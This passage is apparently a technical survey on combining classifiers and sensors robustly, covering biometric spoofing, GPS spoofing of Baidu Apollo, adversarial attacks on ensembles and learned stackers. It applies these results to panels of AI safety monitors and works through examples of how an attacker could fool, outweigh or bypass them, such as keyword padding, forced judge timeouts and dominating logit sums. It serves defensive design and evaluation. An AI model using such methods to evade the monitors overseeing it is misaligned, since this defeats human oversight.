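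Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference to the fingerprint matcher's better separation of genuine users from impostors. If impostors' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that lets in 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Suppose the average genuine score is 16 standard deviations above the impostor average. Fakes that cover 15% of that distance on average score 2.4 standard deviations above the impostor average, so more than half of them pass. The better a matcher separates the two groups, the less convincing a fake has to be, as long as the developer sets the threshold by the false acceptance rate alone. A stricter threshold helps somewhat. When Akhtar and colleagues let in only 0.1% of ordinary impostors, silicone fingers succeeded 10.2% of the time and latex ones 56.3%.

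*Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) reports that fused systems are generally more robust than single matchers, but not always. In Akhtar's tests, faking both traits worked less often against the fused system than faking one trait did against a system that used only that trait.

### More samples and a median

An attacker who fakes one of only two sources controls half the evidence. In *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016) fused five samples from each of 85 artificial users: four fingerprints and a face. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. When an attacker faked one randomly chosen sample, this rate rose from 0% to 2.32% under a rule that summed the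 scores, and from 0.42% to 0.87% under a rule that used the median score.

The median was therefore slightly worse without an attack and better with one. Under either rule, though, an attack could do more damage in practice than these small numbers suggest. Wild and colleagues found the equal-error threshold separately for each attack, but an operator has to choose a threshold before knowing what an attacker will do.

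Faking only the face raised the score sum's error rate to 7.33%, while faking only one fingerprint raised it to 1.19%. Wild and colleagues suspect that the poor quality of the face images contributed. Akhtar, using different matchers and fakes, found fake fingerprints more harmful than fake faces, so a developer can't identify the weak point from the type of sensor.

Wild and colleagues also tried rejecting a user if a separate detector flagged any of the five samples as fake. The detectors were right about 85% of the time, but the error rate rose to about 22% because false alarms add up across the samples, as they do under the OR rule.

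### Satellite positioning in a self-driving car

Biometric systems usually keep their weights fixed after training, but a self-driving car's localization system, which works out where the car is, recalculates its weights with each measurement. It combines GPS, motion sensors and a laser scanner (lidar), whose scans it matches to a detailed map.

Most such systems use a Kalman filter. The filter first predicts the car's position x from its last position and its motion, along with an uncertainty P (a variance). GPS or lidar then supplies a measured position z with its own uncertainty R. In one dimension, the filter computes

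new position = x + K(z − x), with K = P / (P + R)

K is the weight the filter gives the measurement. When R is 1, that weight is 0.09 if the filter is confident, with P = 0.1, and 0.8 if P rises to 4.

The filter also checks for outliers. A common test discards a measurement, or uses only part of it, if (z − x)² / (P + R) exceeds 3.84. At P = 0.1, a measurement can pass if it differs from the prediction by up to 2.06 units, which moves the estimate by up to 0.19. At P = 4, it can differ by up to 4.38 units and move the estimate by up to 3.5. Greater uncertainty in the prediction both increases the measurement's weight and loosens the check on it, so in this example a false measurement can move the estimate almost 19 times as far.

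Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested how false GPS signals affect the filter that estimates position in Baidu's Apollo, which was already running robotaxis in China. The errors were usually too small to drive a car off the road, which takes more than 90 centimeters. Even when the researchers searched for the most damaging signals, 71% of the results moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimeters. But in a few cases the error grew exponentially and passed two meters, because the false signal had pulled the estimate so far from the true position that the filter began to reject the other sources as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect.

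The attack works only when sensor noise and inaccuracies in the algorithms make the filter relatively uncertain. An attacker can't choose when this happens but can wait for it. Shen and colleagues tested the attack on six recorded drives, allowing two minutes for each attempt. With the best attack settings for each drive, at least 97% of attempts produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3% produced one large enough to put it in the oncoming lane. When they had to choose the settings in advance, these rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%. Testing at random moments would have made the filter look much safer than it is against an attacker who can wait.

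An aggregator of monitors could fail in the same way if it weights each monitor by its agreement with the combined result. Once a faked monitor has shifted that result, the monitors that are still correct disagree with it and lose weight.

### Networks that learn to fuse sensors

Many cars detect objects with a neural network that learns to combine camera images and lidar scans, without an explicit weight for each source. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks on such networks through the camera alone, although lidar supplies most of the information about depth. A patch on a vehicle could keep the network from detecting the vehicle, even when the lidar data was intact.

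This result is a reason not to measure risk by a source's average influence. When a system adds up bounded scores, each source can change the total only by a limited amount. A network that mixes its sources internally has no such built-in limit, because an unusual camera image can change how later layers use the lidar data.

Training can reduce this dependence. In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019), Kim and Ghosh trained fusion networks to balance how much performance dropped when each source was corrupted, and designed a simple fusion layer for the same purpose. Their networks withstood the corruption of a single source and kept high accuracy. But they mainly studied corrupted data and left robustness against deliberate attacks for further research.

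### From separate sensors to monitors

The biometric results apply most directly to a captured monitor, meaning one that an attacker has tampered with. The other monitors' scores don't change, just as a face matcher's score doesn't change when only the fingerprint is fake. A developer can copy Akhtar's test by replacing one monitor's scores on known dangerous inputs and counting how many then pass at the threshold in use. The weak silicone fingers are a reason to test small changes in score as well as complete failures.

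The finding that perfect fakes are too pessimistic an assumption is harder to transfer to safety monitors. The fake traits scored between an impostor's and the real person's. An attacker who can optimize a prompt against a probe isn't limited to that range, and might push the probe's score below that of typical harmless text. Assuming that a disguised prompt scores like ordinary harmless text could then be too optimistic.

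The biggest difference from separate sensors is that monitors of one AI system often depend on the same text, whether they read it directly or through activations. A monitor that checks an agent's actions is closer to a separate sensor, because the attacker still needs the agent to carry out the harmful action. For the other monitors, rewording a prompt to mislead one also changes the input to the rest. The new wording may make them more likely to flag the prompt, which helps the defender, or it may mislead them too. Tests that fake one sensor at a time can't show which is more likely.

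## Inputs built to fool several classifiers at once

In a shared-input attack, every classifier on the panel receives the same altered input, so the attacker needs a single change that misleads enough of them. Researchers have measured these attacks best on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A perturbation limit caps the alteration and is often set at 8/255, which lets the attacker shift each color value by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

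Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Most of the tests below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and give the attacker full knowledge of the classifiers. The attacker computes a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats, keeping the total change within the limit. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack may cause errors that this one did not.

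### Adding up weak defenses

By 2017, researchers had proposed many defenses against adversarial examples and broken many of them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defenses could form a strong one when combined. They assumed an attacker who knows the defenses and adapts to them.

One experiment combined three detectors that other researchers had designed to flag adversarial images. The first examined the image, the second examined the classifier's activations, much as a probe does, and the third measured how unusual the activations in the last hidden layer were. Any one detector could reject the image, so the attacker had to mislead the classifier and evade all three detectors.

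He and colleagues measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in color values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. Fooling the classifier took a change of 0.11 without detectors and 0.18, about 60% more, with all three. Spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, the larger change is still less than one of the 255 steps in each value's range.

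Many images built to evade one detector also evaded another. Images built to evade only the first detector also evaded the second 43% of the time and the third 96% of the time. Images built to evade only the second evaded the first 51% of the time and the third 92% of the time. The third detector added little to the panel, because an attacker who evaded either of the others usually evaded it too. Images built against the third detector evaded the other two only about 20% of the time.

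He and colleagues also attacked two combinations whose parts were meant to complement each other. The first, feature squeezing, compares a classifier's outputs on the original image, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on handwritten digits against attackers unaware of the defense. He and colleagues evaded it on every digit they tried, with 23% more change to the image than they needed to beat the color reduction alone. The second was an ensemble (a group of models whose outputs are combined) of one general classifier and many specialists, which took 81% more change to fool than a single classifier. Combining defenses usually made attacks somewhat harder but did not stop them.

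### Ensembles trained to disagree

A developer could counter shared blind spots by training the members to have different ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) represents the alterations that fool each model as a region. An alteration that fools the ensemble has to lie where the regions of several members overlap, and diversity training is meant to shrink that overlap.

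Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Three of the defenses were ensembles that relied on differences between their members. The limits in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Ensemble | Reported robust accuracy | Robust accuracy in the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Members trained for diverse predictions | 48% (limit 0.01) | 0% (limit 0.01) |
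| Error-correcting codes | 57% (limit 0.031) | under 5% (limit 0.031) |
| Majority vote of models with different numerical precision | 13.5% (limit 0.1) | 1.5% (limit 0.031) |

The first ensemble's training rewarded its members for distributing probability differently among the wrong classes. The original test used attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%, and a different type of attack, repeated a few times, brought it to zero. The ensemble did not change between tests, so most of its apparent robustness came from attacks that had stopped too early.

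In the second ensemble, each member learned a different division of the ten classes into two groups. The members' answers formed a code, and the ensemble chose the class whose code was closest. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the ensemble reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly gray. They found that the formula for merging the members' outputs was so numerically unstable that attackers got no useful gradient from it. When they removed the unstable steps and attacked the members' raw scores, accuracy fell below 20%. Repeated attempts at every wrong class brought it below 5%.

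Researchers call this gradient masking. The classifier is still easy to fool, but the attacker can no longer use the gradient to work out how. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already called for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs after seeing the finished defense. Most of the thirteen defenses had gone through some kind of adaptive test before Tramèr and colleagues broke them. So a developer who reports that a panel survived an adaptive attack also needs to show that the attack was a good one.

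### When a score sum does worse than its best member

The most reliable way to make an image classifier more robust is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model to label them correctly. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) combined three models trained this way, one with the standard method, one with a variant called TRADES and one with a variant called MART. An image classifier produces one logit per class, and the score sum adds the three models' logits and chooses the class with the highest total.

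| Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, alone | 46.9% |
| TRADES, alone | 54.1% |
| MART, alone | 54.9% |
| Score sum of all three | 51.9% |
| Majority vote of all three | 57.3% |

The sum of the three models' logits did three points worse than MART alone. Devvrit and colleagues then tested each model separately on the images they had built to fool the sum. TRADES labeled 65.5% of them correctly and MART 66.8%, but the standard model only 48.8%. Most of the images had fooled just one of the three models. Although the models had equal weight, the standard model's logits for the wrong class were high enough to outweigh those of the other two.

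The same can happen in a panel of monitors that adds logits. Suppose three monitors with equal weights give a dangerous prompt logits of 2, 1.5 and −4, and the panel blocks when the sum is above zero. The sum is −0.5, so the prompt passes. A majority vote would block it, because two of the three monitors flag it. Averaging the probabilities and blocking above 0.5 would also work. The probabilities are 0.88, 0.82 and 0.02, which average 0.57. Because a probability can't fall below zero, the third monitor has a limited effect on the average.

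A monitor can dominate a score sum through the scale of its scores as well as its weight. Doubling all of its logits has the same effect as doubling its weight, but only the second change shows up in a list of weights. Weights fitted to ordinary inputs compensate for each monitor's usual range of scores, but an attacker can push a score outside that range. The nearly even weights in Anthropic's cascade therefore don't establish how much influence each monitor would have on an attacker's inputs, because that also depends on how far the attacker can move each logit.

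The sum did better when its members were similar. Three TRADES models that differed only in their random starting points reached 56.4% as a sum, compared with 54.1% for one alone. Devvrit and colleagues also tried sums of models drawn from five training methods whose robust accuracies were within 0.7 points of each other. The best of these sums reached 57.9%, while the best majority vote reached 59.2%. Including a clearly weaker model therefore probably caused much of the sum's disadvantage in the first experiment.

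### Why a vote is hard to test

A majority vote gives each member one vote, however confident it is. This also makes the vote hard to attack with a gradient. A tiny change to an image almost never changes any member's answer, so the vote count stays the same and its gradient is zero. The count changes only when the image crosses a member's decision boundary, and until then the attacker can't tell from the count which changes move the image closer to one.

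Testers therefore attack a smooth substitute for the vote, usually a sum of the members' scores, and check whether the resulting images also fool the vote. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the probabilities from the mixed-precision ensemble's three members, which reduced the accuracy of the vote to 1.5%.

Attacking the score sum worked much less well against the three hardened models, leaving their majority vote with 65.2% robust accuracy. Devvrit and colleagues then designed an attack for the vote, which at each step targets the least confident of the members that are still right. This reduced the accuracy to 57.3%. The first attack was probably weaker because it can beat the sum by pushing the weakest member further and further into error. Once that member votes wrongly, pushing it further doesn't affect the majority, so the attacker has to mislead a second member.

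The weaker test also exaggerated the benefit of diversity. A vote of three different models appeared 6.4 points more robust than a vote of three TRADES models with the substitute, but only 2.4 points more robust with the attack designed for voting. A developer who used the weaker test to choose between these panels would still pick the better one, but would greatly overestimate its robustness.

Devvrit and colleagues also ran an attack that uses only the final answer, as an outsider probing a panel of monitors might. It reduced the three-model vote's accuracy to 62.6%, about five points higher than under the best attack with full access. Hiding the members' scores made the attacker less effective, but most of the successful attacks didn't depend on seeing them.

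### A stronger attack reverses the ranking

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) argued in *MORA* that even standard attack suites overestimate the robustness of ensembles. In an ensemble trained for diversity, the members' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel when an attacker adds them. The MORA attack reweights the members at every step to focus on those that would change the combined answer most.

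Yu and colleagues applied MORA to ensembles from four diversity-training methods, including the one that Tramèr and colleagues had broken. Each ensemble had three, five or eight members and combined their outputs by summing probabilities, summing logits or taking a majority vote. When Yu and colleagues reran the original kind of test on a three-member, majority-vote ensemble trained with the broken method, it appeared to keep 41.6% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.01. MORA reduced that to 0.3%.

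The most informative results come from ensembles that combined adversarial training with DVERGE, a method that trains each member on images that fool another member. The limit was 0.03.

| Members | Logit sum, earlier test | Logit sum, MORA | Majority vote, earlier test | Majority vote, MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 38.2% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 40.9% | 47.7% | 36.0% |
| 8 | 40.5% | 39.4% | 38.9% | 34.0% |

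With three members, the vote looked 14 points better than the sum in the earlier test but was four points worse under MORA. The sum's result barely changed, because the sum has a usable gradient and the earlier attack had already found most of its errors.

The sum did better even though an attacker could defeat it by fooling fewer members. In some of the eight-member ensembles without adversarial training, fooling two members was enough to beat a logit sum, while beating a vote required fooling at least half. The sum may have done better because a vote also ignores confidence when the confident member is right. If three monitors give a dangerous prompt logits of −0.1, −0.1 and 3, a majority vote lets it through because two monitors score just below the alarm threshold, but a logit sum blocks it because the total is 2.8. An attacker who faces a vote only has to push a majority slightly past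 their thresholds.

These results don't directly contradict those of Devvrit and colleagues, whose three models had different training methods and differed in strength, while the members of each DVERGE ensemble had the same training. In Devvrit and colleagues' results, three TRADES models also did slightly better as a sum (56.4%) than as a vote (54.9%). A vote seems most useful when one member is much easier to fool than the others, and a sum when the members are about equally robust and their scores have similar ranges.

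A better attack might still change the earlier ranking. On the hardened three-member DVERGE vote, MORA's result was 1.7 points lower than AutoAttack's, a standard suite of attacks. On one vote of eight models without adversarial training, it was 11 points lower. Devvrit and colleagues had already adapted AutoAttack to voting, so a better attack may improve on it by less. Even so, the vote led the best single model by only 2.5 points, and a stronger attack could erase that lead.

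Adding members didn't make the DVERGE ensembles more robust either. Going from three to eight members raised the majority vote's accuracy on unaltered images from 83.7% to 86.5% but lowered its robust accuracy by about four points. Summing the members' outputs instead of taking a vote gave the same pattern. A developer who measured accuracy only on unaltered images would have seen the improvement and missed the loss of robustness.

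### A combining rule that hid its own weakness

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) designed an aggregator, CrossMax, to prevent any single member from dominating the result. They warned that averaging logits creates a "single point of failure", since an attacker can concentrate on raising one member's score. CrossMax first subtracts each member's highest logit from all of that member's logits, so that each member's top class scores zero. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting score across members from every member's score and takes the median, or a chosen rank such as the third highest.

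In an experiment with ten ordinary classifiers and a limit of 4/255, the full CrossMax rule kept 22% robust accuracy, compared with 4% for the median without the two subtractions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan then used CrossMax to combine predictions from different layers of one network, which received several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. Without adversarial training, their best combinations reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 result was above the best published at the time.

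Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retested the design using the published code. Their version had 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked the modified model, and tried the resulting images on the unmodified defense. This, combined with averaging over the defense's random noise and some further tuning, reduced robust accuracy to 11%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 48% to 14%.

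Zhang and colleagues considered whether CrossMax makes the classifier robust or only masks the gradient. Their results support masking, because images built without any knowledge of CrossMax fooled it more often than images built by attacking it directly. A developer can run the same check on a new aggregator by building inputs that fool the panel under a plain average, then testing them under the new rule.

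Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the first version of the retest had exceeded the perturbation limit by up to 20 times. Each stage of the attack measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program. Some robustness remains, as Fort says, but far less than originally claimed.

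### Ensembles since 2023

Later work has mostly tried to harden the members instead of relying on their differences. Philippon and Gagné returned to error-correcting output codes, one of the designs that Tramèr and colleagues had broken, in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023). They found that improved versions resisted adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles, and that adversarial training designed for these codes helped further, but concluded that most ensemble defenses remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Learning from Peers* (2025) combines adversarial training with an objective for the whole ensemble, and reports that attacks on one member transfer to the others less often than with earlier methods.

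*CEAR* (2026) trains an ensemble of classifiers on noisy images and combines their answers by voting. It extends a method for proving that no change below a certain size can alter the ensemble's answer. It also adds noise to the classifiers' logits to hinder attackers who use gradients. After the CrossMax episode, the proof is a stronger reason for confidence than the logit noise, because an attacker can often average such noise away.

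Ensembles can fail even against attackers who haven't studied them. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors with attacks built against other models. These attacks succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote, 55% against an average of probabilities and 52% against a stacked model. The differences are small, and an attacker who targeted the ensembles directly would probably do better against all three.

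### From images to text

Attacks also transfer between text classifiers, which are more like the monitors around a language model. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which altered texts always fooled the classifier they were built for, and fooled two classifiers with different architectures 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. A majority vote of the three would have failed on at least 90.2% of the texts, because the first classifier was always wrong and one more wrong vote makes a majority. According to the 2025 paper, a learned weighting can make the problem worse if it favors classifiers that are easier to fool.

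The image results don't predict the robust accuracy of a panel of text monitors. A prompt has no natural perturbation limit, so an attacker can completely rewrite a dangerous request as long as the AI system still answers it. This gives far more freedom than shifting colors by 8 steps. But text changes in whole tokens, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in tiny steps as with pixels, and an outsider usually can't see the monitors' scores. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) also treats the attack as a game and proves that finding one input that fools several classifiers gets harder in principle as their number grows, though most panels have only a few members.

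A developer might check a particular panel with a newer measure from *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026). It counts how many different altered versions of an input an attacker needs so that each of a chosen share of models fails on at least one version. An attacker needed more versions against handwritten-digit classifiers that differed in architecture and training than against classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. After 20 varied classifiers received further training on labels from one shared teacher model, an attacker needed fewer versions to break 85% of them. Attacks on the individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before, so testing each one separately would have missed the change.

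A panel receives only one version of each input, so its developer needs to know whether a single version can fool enough members to get past the aggregator. If fooling that many members takes at least two versions, the attacker can't beat the panel with that input. But the method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues gives only an upper bound on the number of versions needed, so when it reports two, a better search might still find one version that works.

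## Stackers, gates and cascades as weak points

A learned aggregator can wrongly let a prompt through even when most monitors gave it high scores. A stacker (the second model in a stacking system) can do this because of gaps in its training data. Gates and cascades can do it because they decide which monitors count at all.

### How a stacker learns from held-out scores

A stacker learns from examples of the members' scores, each paired with the correct answer. The developer can't use the members' scores on their own training examples, because a model usually does better on examples it has already seen, and the stacker would learn to trust it too much. The usual procedure is:

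1. Split the labelled examples into, say, five parts.
2. Train every member on four parts and let it score the fifth. Repeat this until each example has scores from members that never saw it.
3. Train the stacker to predict the labels from these scores.
4. Retrain the members on all the examples and put the stacker on top.

A developer who combines finished monitors can skip the first two steps and collect scores on new labelled examples.

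*Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018) describes a stacker that combined the malware classifiers in Microsoft's antivirus service. At first it appeared to detect 92.2% of malware, but some of its inputs had leaked the labels. With the known leaks removed, it detected 82.0%.

A learned rule can do better than an average. In one example, three classifiers scored a malicious file between 0.06 and 0.08, and a fourth scored it 0.99. The average is 0.30, but two of Microsoft's three combined models rated the file 0.84 and 0.91. The third rated it 0.27.

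### Scores the stacker has never seen

Monitors that read the same prompt usually agree to some extent, so the aggregator's training data contains few cases of extreme disagreement. An attacker who optimizes a prompt against one monitor produces such cases.

In the stacker from the first example, σ(−5 + 6s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + 2s₂s₃), s₁ is the probe's score. If an attacker lowers it to 0.05 while the classifier and the judge still give 0.90 and 0.95, the output is σ(−0.24) = 0.44, so the prompt passes despite two very high scores. If the training data had no prompts like this, nothing in it would have shown that the probe's weight of 6 was too high for them.

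Parikh and colleagues tested their stacker with one compromised classifier and reported that it was robust at a 1% false positive rate. When they added ten classifiers that output random scores, detection fell only from 96.18% to 95.85%, and false positives rose from 0.87% to 0.91%. This is good evidence that a stacker can perform well despite useless classifiers. A monitor controlled by an attacker is harder to discount, because it may have an excellent record.

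Many of Microsoft's classifiers return no score for a given file, since each handles only certain file types or situations. Parikh and colleagues suggest including which scores are missing as an input to the stacker. That helps on ordinary files, but it also gives the attacker something else to manipulate. If a judge tends to time out on long, harmless documents, a stacker could learn to treat a missing score as a sign that the input is safe, and an attacker could then make a prompt long enough to cause a timeout.

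### When a second alarm lowers suspicion

A stacker can also learn to treat an additional alarm as evidence that a prompt is safer. Suppose a panel consists of a probe and a keyword filter, and the developer has 1,300 labelled prompts.

| Alarms | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Filter only | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Probe only | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Both | 20 | 80 | 20% |

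The last row could come from news reports and safety courses, which discuss dangerous subjects openly and set off both monitors. People with bad intentions avoid the obvious keywords, so they set off only the probe. A stacker that fits these data exactly is

σ(−4.60 + 1.65 × filter + 5.00 × probe − 3.44 × filter × probe)

where each alarm counts as 1 and silence as 0. If the developer considers a missed danger twice as bad as a false alarm, the panel should block whenever the probability of danger exceeds one third. It therefore blocks prompts that set off only the probe and lets through those that set off both. An attacker whose prompt sets off the probe can paste in a paragraph full of forbidden keywords, and the output drops from 0.60 to 0.20.

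A monotone rule, one whose output never falls when some inputs rise and none fall, prevents this. The monotone rule that best fits the table gives the last two rows the same probability, 80 out of 200, or 40%, so the panel now blocks both. On the original data it catches 80 dangerous prompts instead of 60, but false alarms rise from 40 to 120. The sum of false alarms and twice the missed dangerous prompts rises from 110 to 150. But if all 60 people in the third row add keywords, the original stacker catches no dangerous prompts, while the monotone one still catches 80.

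The monotonicity constraint doesn't limit how much one monitor can influence the result. A weighted sum with positive weights is monotone even if the probe has 60% of the weight. The constraint guarantees only that an attacker has to lower at least one monitor's score to get a blocked prompt through.

### What monotone malware detectors cost

Malware researchers have measured this trade-off in the detectors themselves, not in stackers. Attackers usually add harmless-looking material to a malicious program, because removing anything could break it. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues blocked this attack in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) by setting every negative weight to zero after each training step, so that added material could only raise the score. Evasion fell to almost 0% for malware and to 0% for spam. The researchers warn that some loss of accuracy is likely,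 because the detector can no longer use signs that a file is harmless.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, estimated the detection lost to a monotone constraint on more than a million programs. They examined which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. Importing an extra library is easy, for example, but removing one that the malware uses is not. They dropped the features that were easy to change in both directions and trained a monotone set of decision trees on the rest. At a false positive rate of about 1%, it detected 61.9% of malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier. The dropped features and the constraint both contribute to this 13-point loss, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

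They recovered most of the loss by blocking a file if either classifier flagged it. One such pair detected 73% of the malware. The monotone classifier caught 56%, which an attacker couldn't hide with any of the easy changes, and the ordinary classifier caught another 17% that an attacker could hide. A developer could combine a monotone and an unrestricted stacker in the same way.

Microsoft later used monotone models in its antivirus software, and points out that an attacker has to remove malicious features instead of adding clean ones. Monotone models can also perform much closer to ordinary ones than Incer and colleagues found. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone classifiers averaged 99% accuracy with under 2% false positives, compared with 99.9% and 0.07% for an ordinary network, but the dataset was small.

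The constraint has to cover every stage through which added material can lower the score. According to *Mal2GCN* (2021), later studies evaded a network that Fleshman and colleagues had expected to be safe, and constraining only one of Mal2GCN's two stages wasn't enough. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) measured the difference on Android apps, with an attacker who could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Evasion is the share of detected malware that the strongest attack disguised.

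| Detector | F1 | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.5 | 100% |
| Non-negative weights in the last layer only | 17.5 | 100% |
| Non-negative weights in every layer | 13.1 | 0% |
| Strongest-evidence design, unconstrained | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Strongest-evidence design, monotone last layer | 38.4 | 0% |

The network in the first three rows adds up evidence from all of an app's features, so harmless features can cancel malicious ones. Herzog and colleagues' design instead keeps the highest value that any feature produces on each of 200 internal measures. Adding features can't lower a maximum, so only the last layer needs the constraint. Harmless text can similarly dilute the score of a monitor that averages over a long conversation. Taking the highest score of any passage would prevent this but cause more false alarms.

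The constraint probably hurts performance less in a stacker of safety monitors than in a malware detector. The stacker's inputs are a few scores that are all supposed to rise with danger, so a negative weight often reflects a quirk of the training data. But it can also reflect a real pattern, as in the table with the two alarms.

The larger problem is that attackers can often lower a monitor's score. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove that a monotone detector is safe if no change available to the attacker lowers any input. A standard set of features doesn't meet this condition because it includes proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding other material. On that set, a monotone network resisted attacks on 71.5% of samples and an ordinary one on 82.0%. On 40 features they chose for being hard to lower, both networks resisted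 every attack, but the monotone one had an AUROC of 69.0% instead of 89.9%.

Gimenez and colleagues then trained a layer to find combinations of features whose values known attacks don't lower. For example, if an attacker replaces one system command with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls but the sum of the two counts stays the same. With this layer, a monotone network resisted attacks on 96.0% of samples and had an AUROC of 93.0%. This approach could work for monitors if disguising a prompt to lower one monitor's suspicion score reliably raises another's. But the layer learns from examples of attacks, so it offers no guarantee against new ones.

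### Rare dangers and a panel of ten judges

A stacker trained to make as few errors as possible may ignore a monitor for a rare danger. Suppose the training data contains 99,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 dangerous ones, including ten about biological weapons. A specialized monitor catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless prompts, or 99. When no other monitor raises an alarm, the stacker makes fewer errors by ignoring this one, since it misses ten dangerous prompts but avoids 99 false alarms. To change that, the developer would have to count each of the ten about ten times as heavily, or let the specialized monitor block prompts without the stacker's agreement.

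In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) found a possible case of this in a panel of ten language-model judges. Each judge rated replies on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness, and the aggregators learned to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. The overall ratings came from a language model rather than people. The model played 14 characters, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each of 2,000 replies, the rating came from one character chosen at random.

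R² is the share of the variation in these ratings that a method explains.

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.578 |
| Sum of one fitted curve per judge | 0.575 |
| Fitted straight line | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Best single judge | 0.353 |

The straight line only rescales a simple score such as the mean, but it accounts for more than half of the improvement over the mean. Learning therefore seems to help more by matching the scale of the ratings than by deciding which judges to trust.

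The harmlessness judge was among the three that contributed least to the predictions, along with the judges for honesty and explanatory depth. Sprejer and colleagues call this concerning for safety-critical uses. Their measure of importance is one minus a p-value, so it reflects how strong the evidence is that a judge's scores help predict the ratings, not how much those scores can change the total. The harmlessness judge probably had little to contribute because few of the replies were dangerous. An aggregator trained on such data could still be a poor safeguard. Sprejer and colleagues also mention no monotonicity constraint, so a judge's curve could slope the wrong way over part of its range. A developer can see that by plotting the ten curves, but not by looking at the weights of the neural network.

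Sprejer and colleagues then distorted the judges' scores, making the judges harsher, more generous or less willing to give extreme scores, without changing the order of the scores. The R² of the mean fell by up to 40%, while the learned aggregators stayed fairly stable. They attribute this to the adjustments an aggregator learns for each judge in training, but don't say whether they refitted the aggregators to the distorted scores. This matters because if every judge's score rises by half a point, a refitted aggregator can subtract the half point, while an aggregator with its old weights would pass the shift on to its output.

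Even without refitting, the result would provide little evidence about attacks, because the distortions were the same for every reply, whereas an attacker changes the scores of chosen inputs and can change their order. The aggregators were less robust to bad training labels. R² fell below 0.40 when half of the simulated raters avoided extreme ratings or consistently rated too high or too low. An attacker who can influence the feedback to a panel that keeps learning could exploit this.

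### How much a stacker amplifies small changes

An attacker may also be able to shift every monitor's score slightly. Whether the shifts add up to a wrong decision depends on how sensitive the stacker is. Mathematicians measure sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The local Lipschitz constant considers only changes up to a certain size. Tholeti and Kalyani (2022), in *The robust way to stack and bag*, derive a limit for a complete stack. If the input changes by a distance d, a member with constant Lᵢ changes its output by at most Lᵢd. All the outputs together, treated as one long vector, then change by at most √(L₁² + … + Lₙ²) × d. The stacker magnifies this by at most its own constant, L(stacker), so for the stack as a whole

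L(stack) ≤ L(stacker) × √(L₁² + … + Lₙ²)

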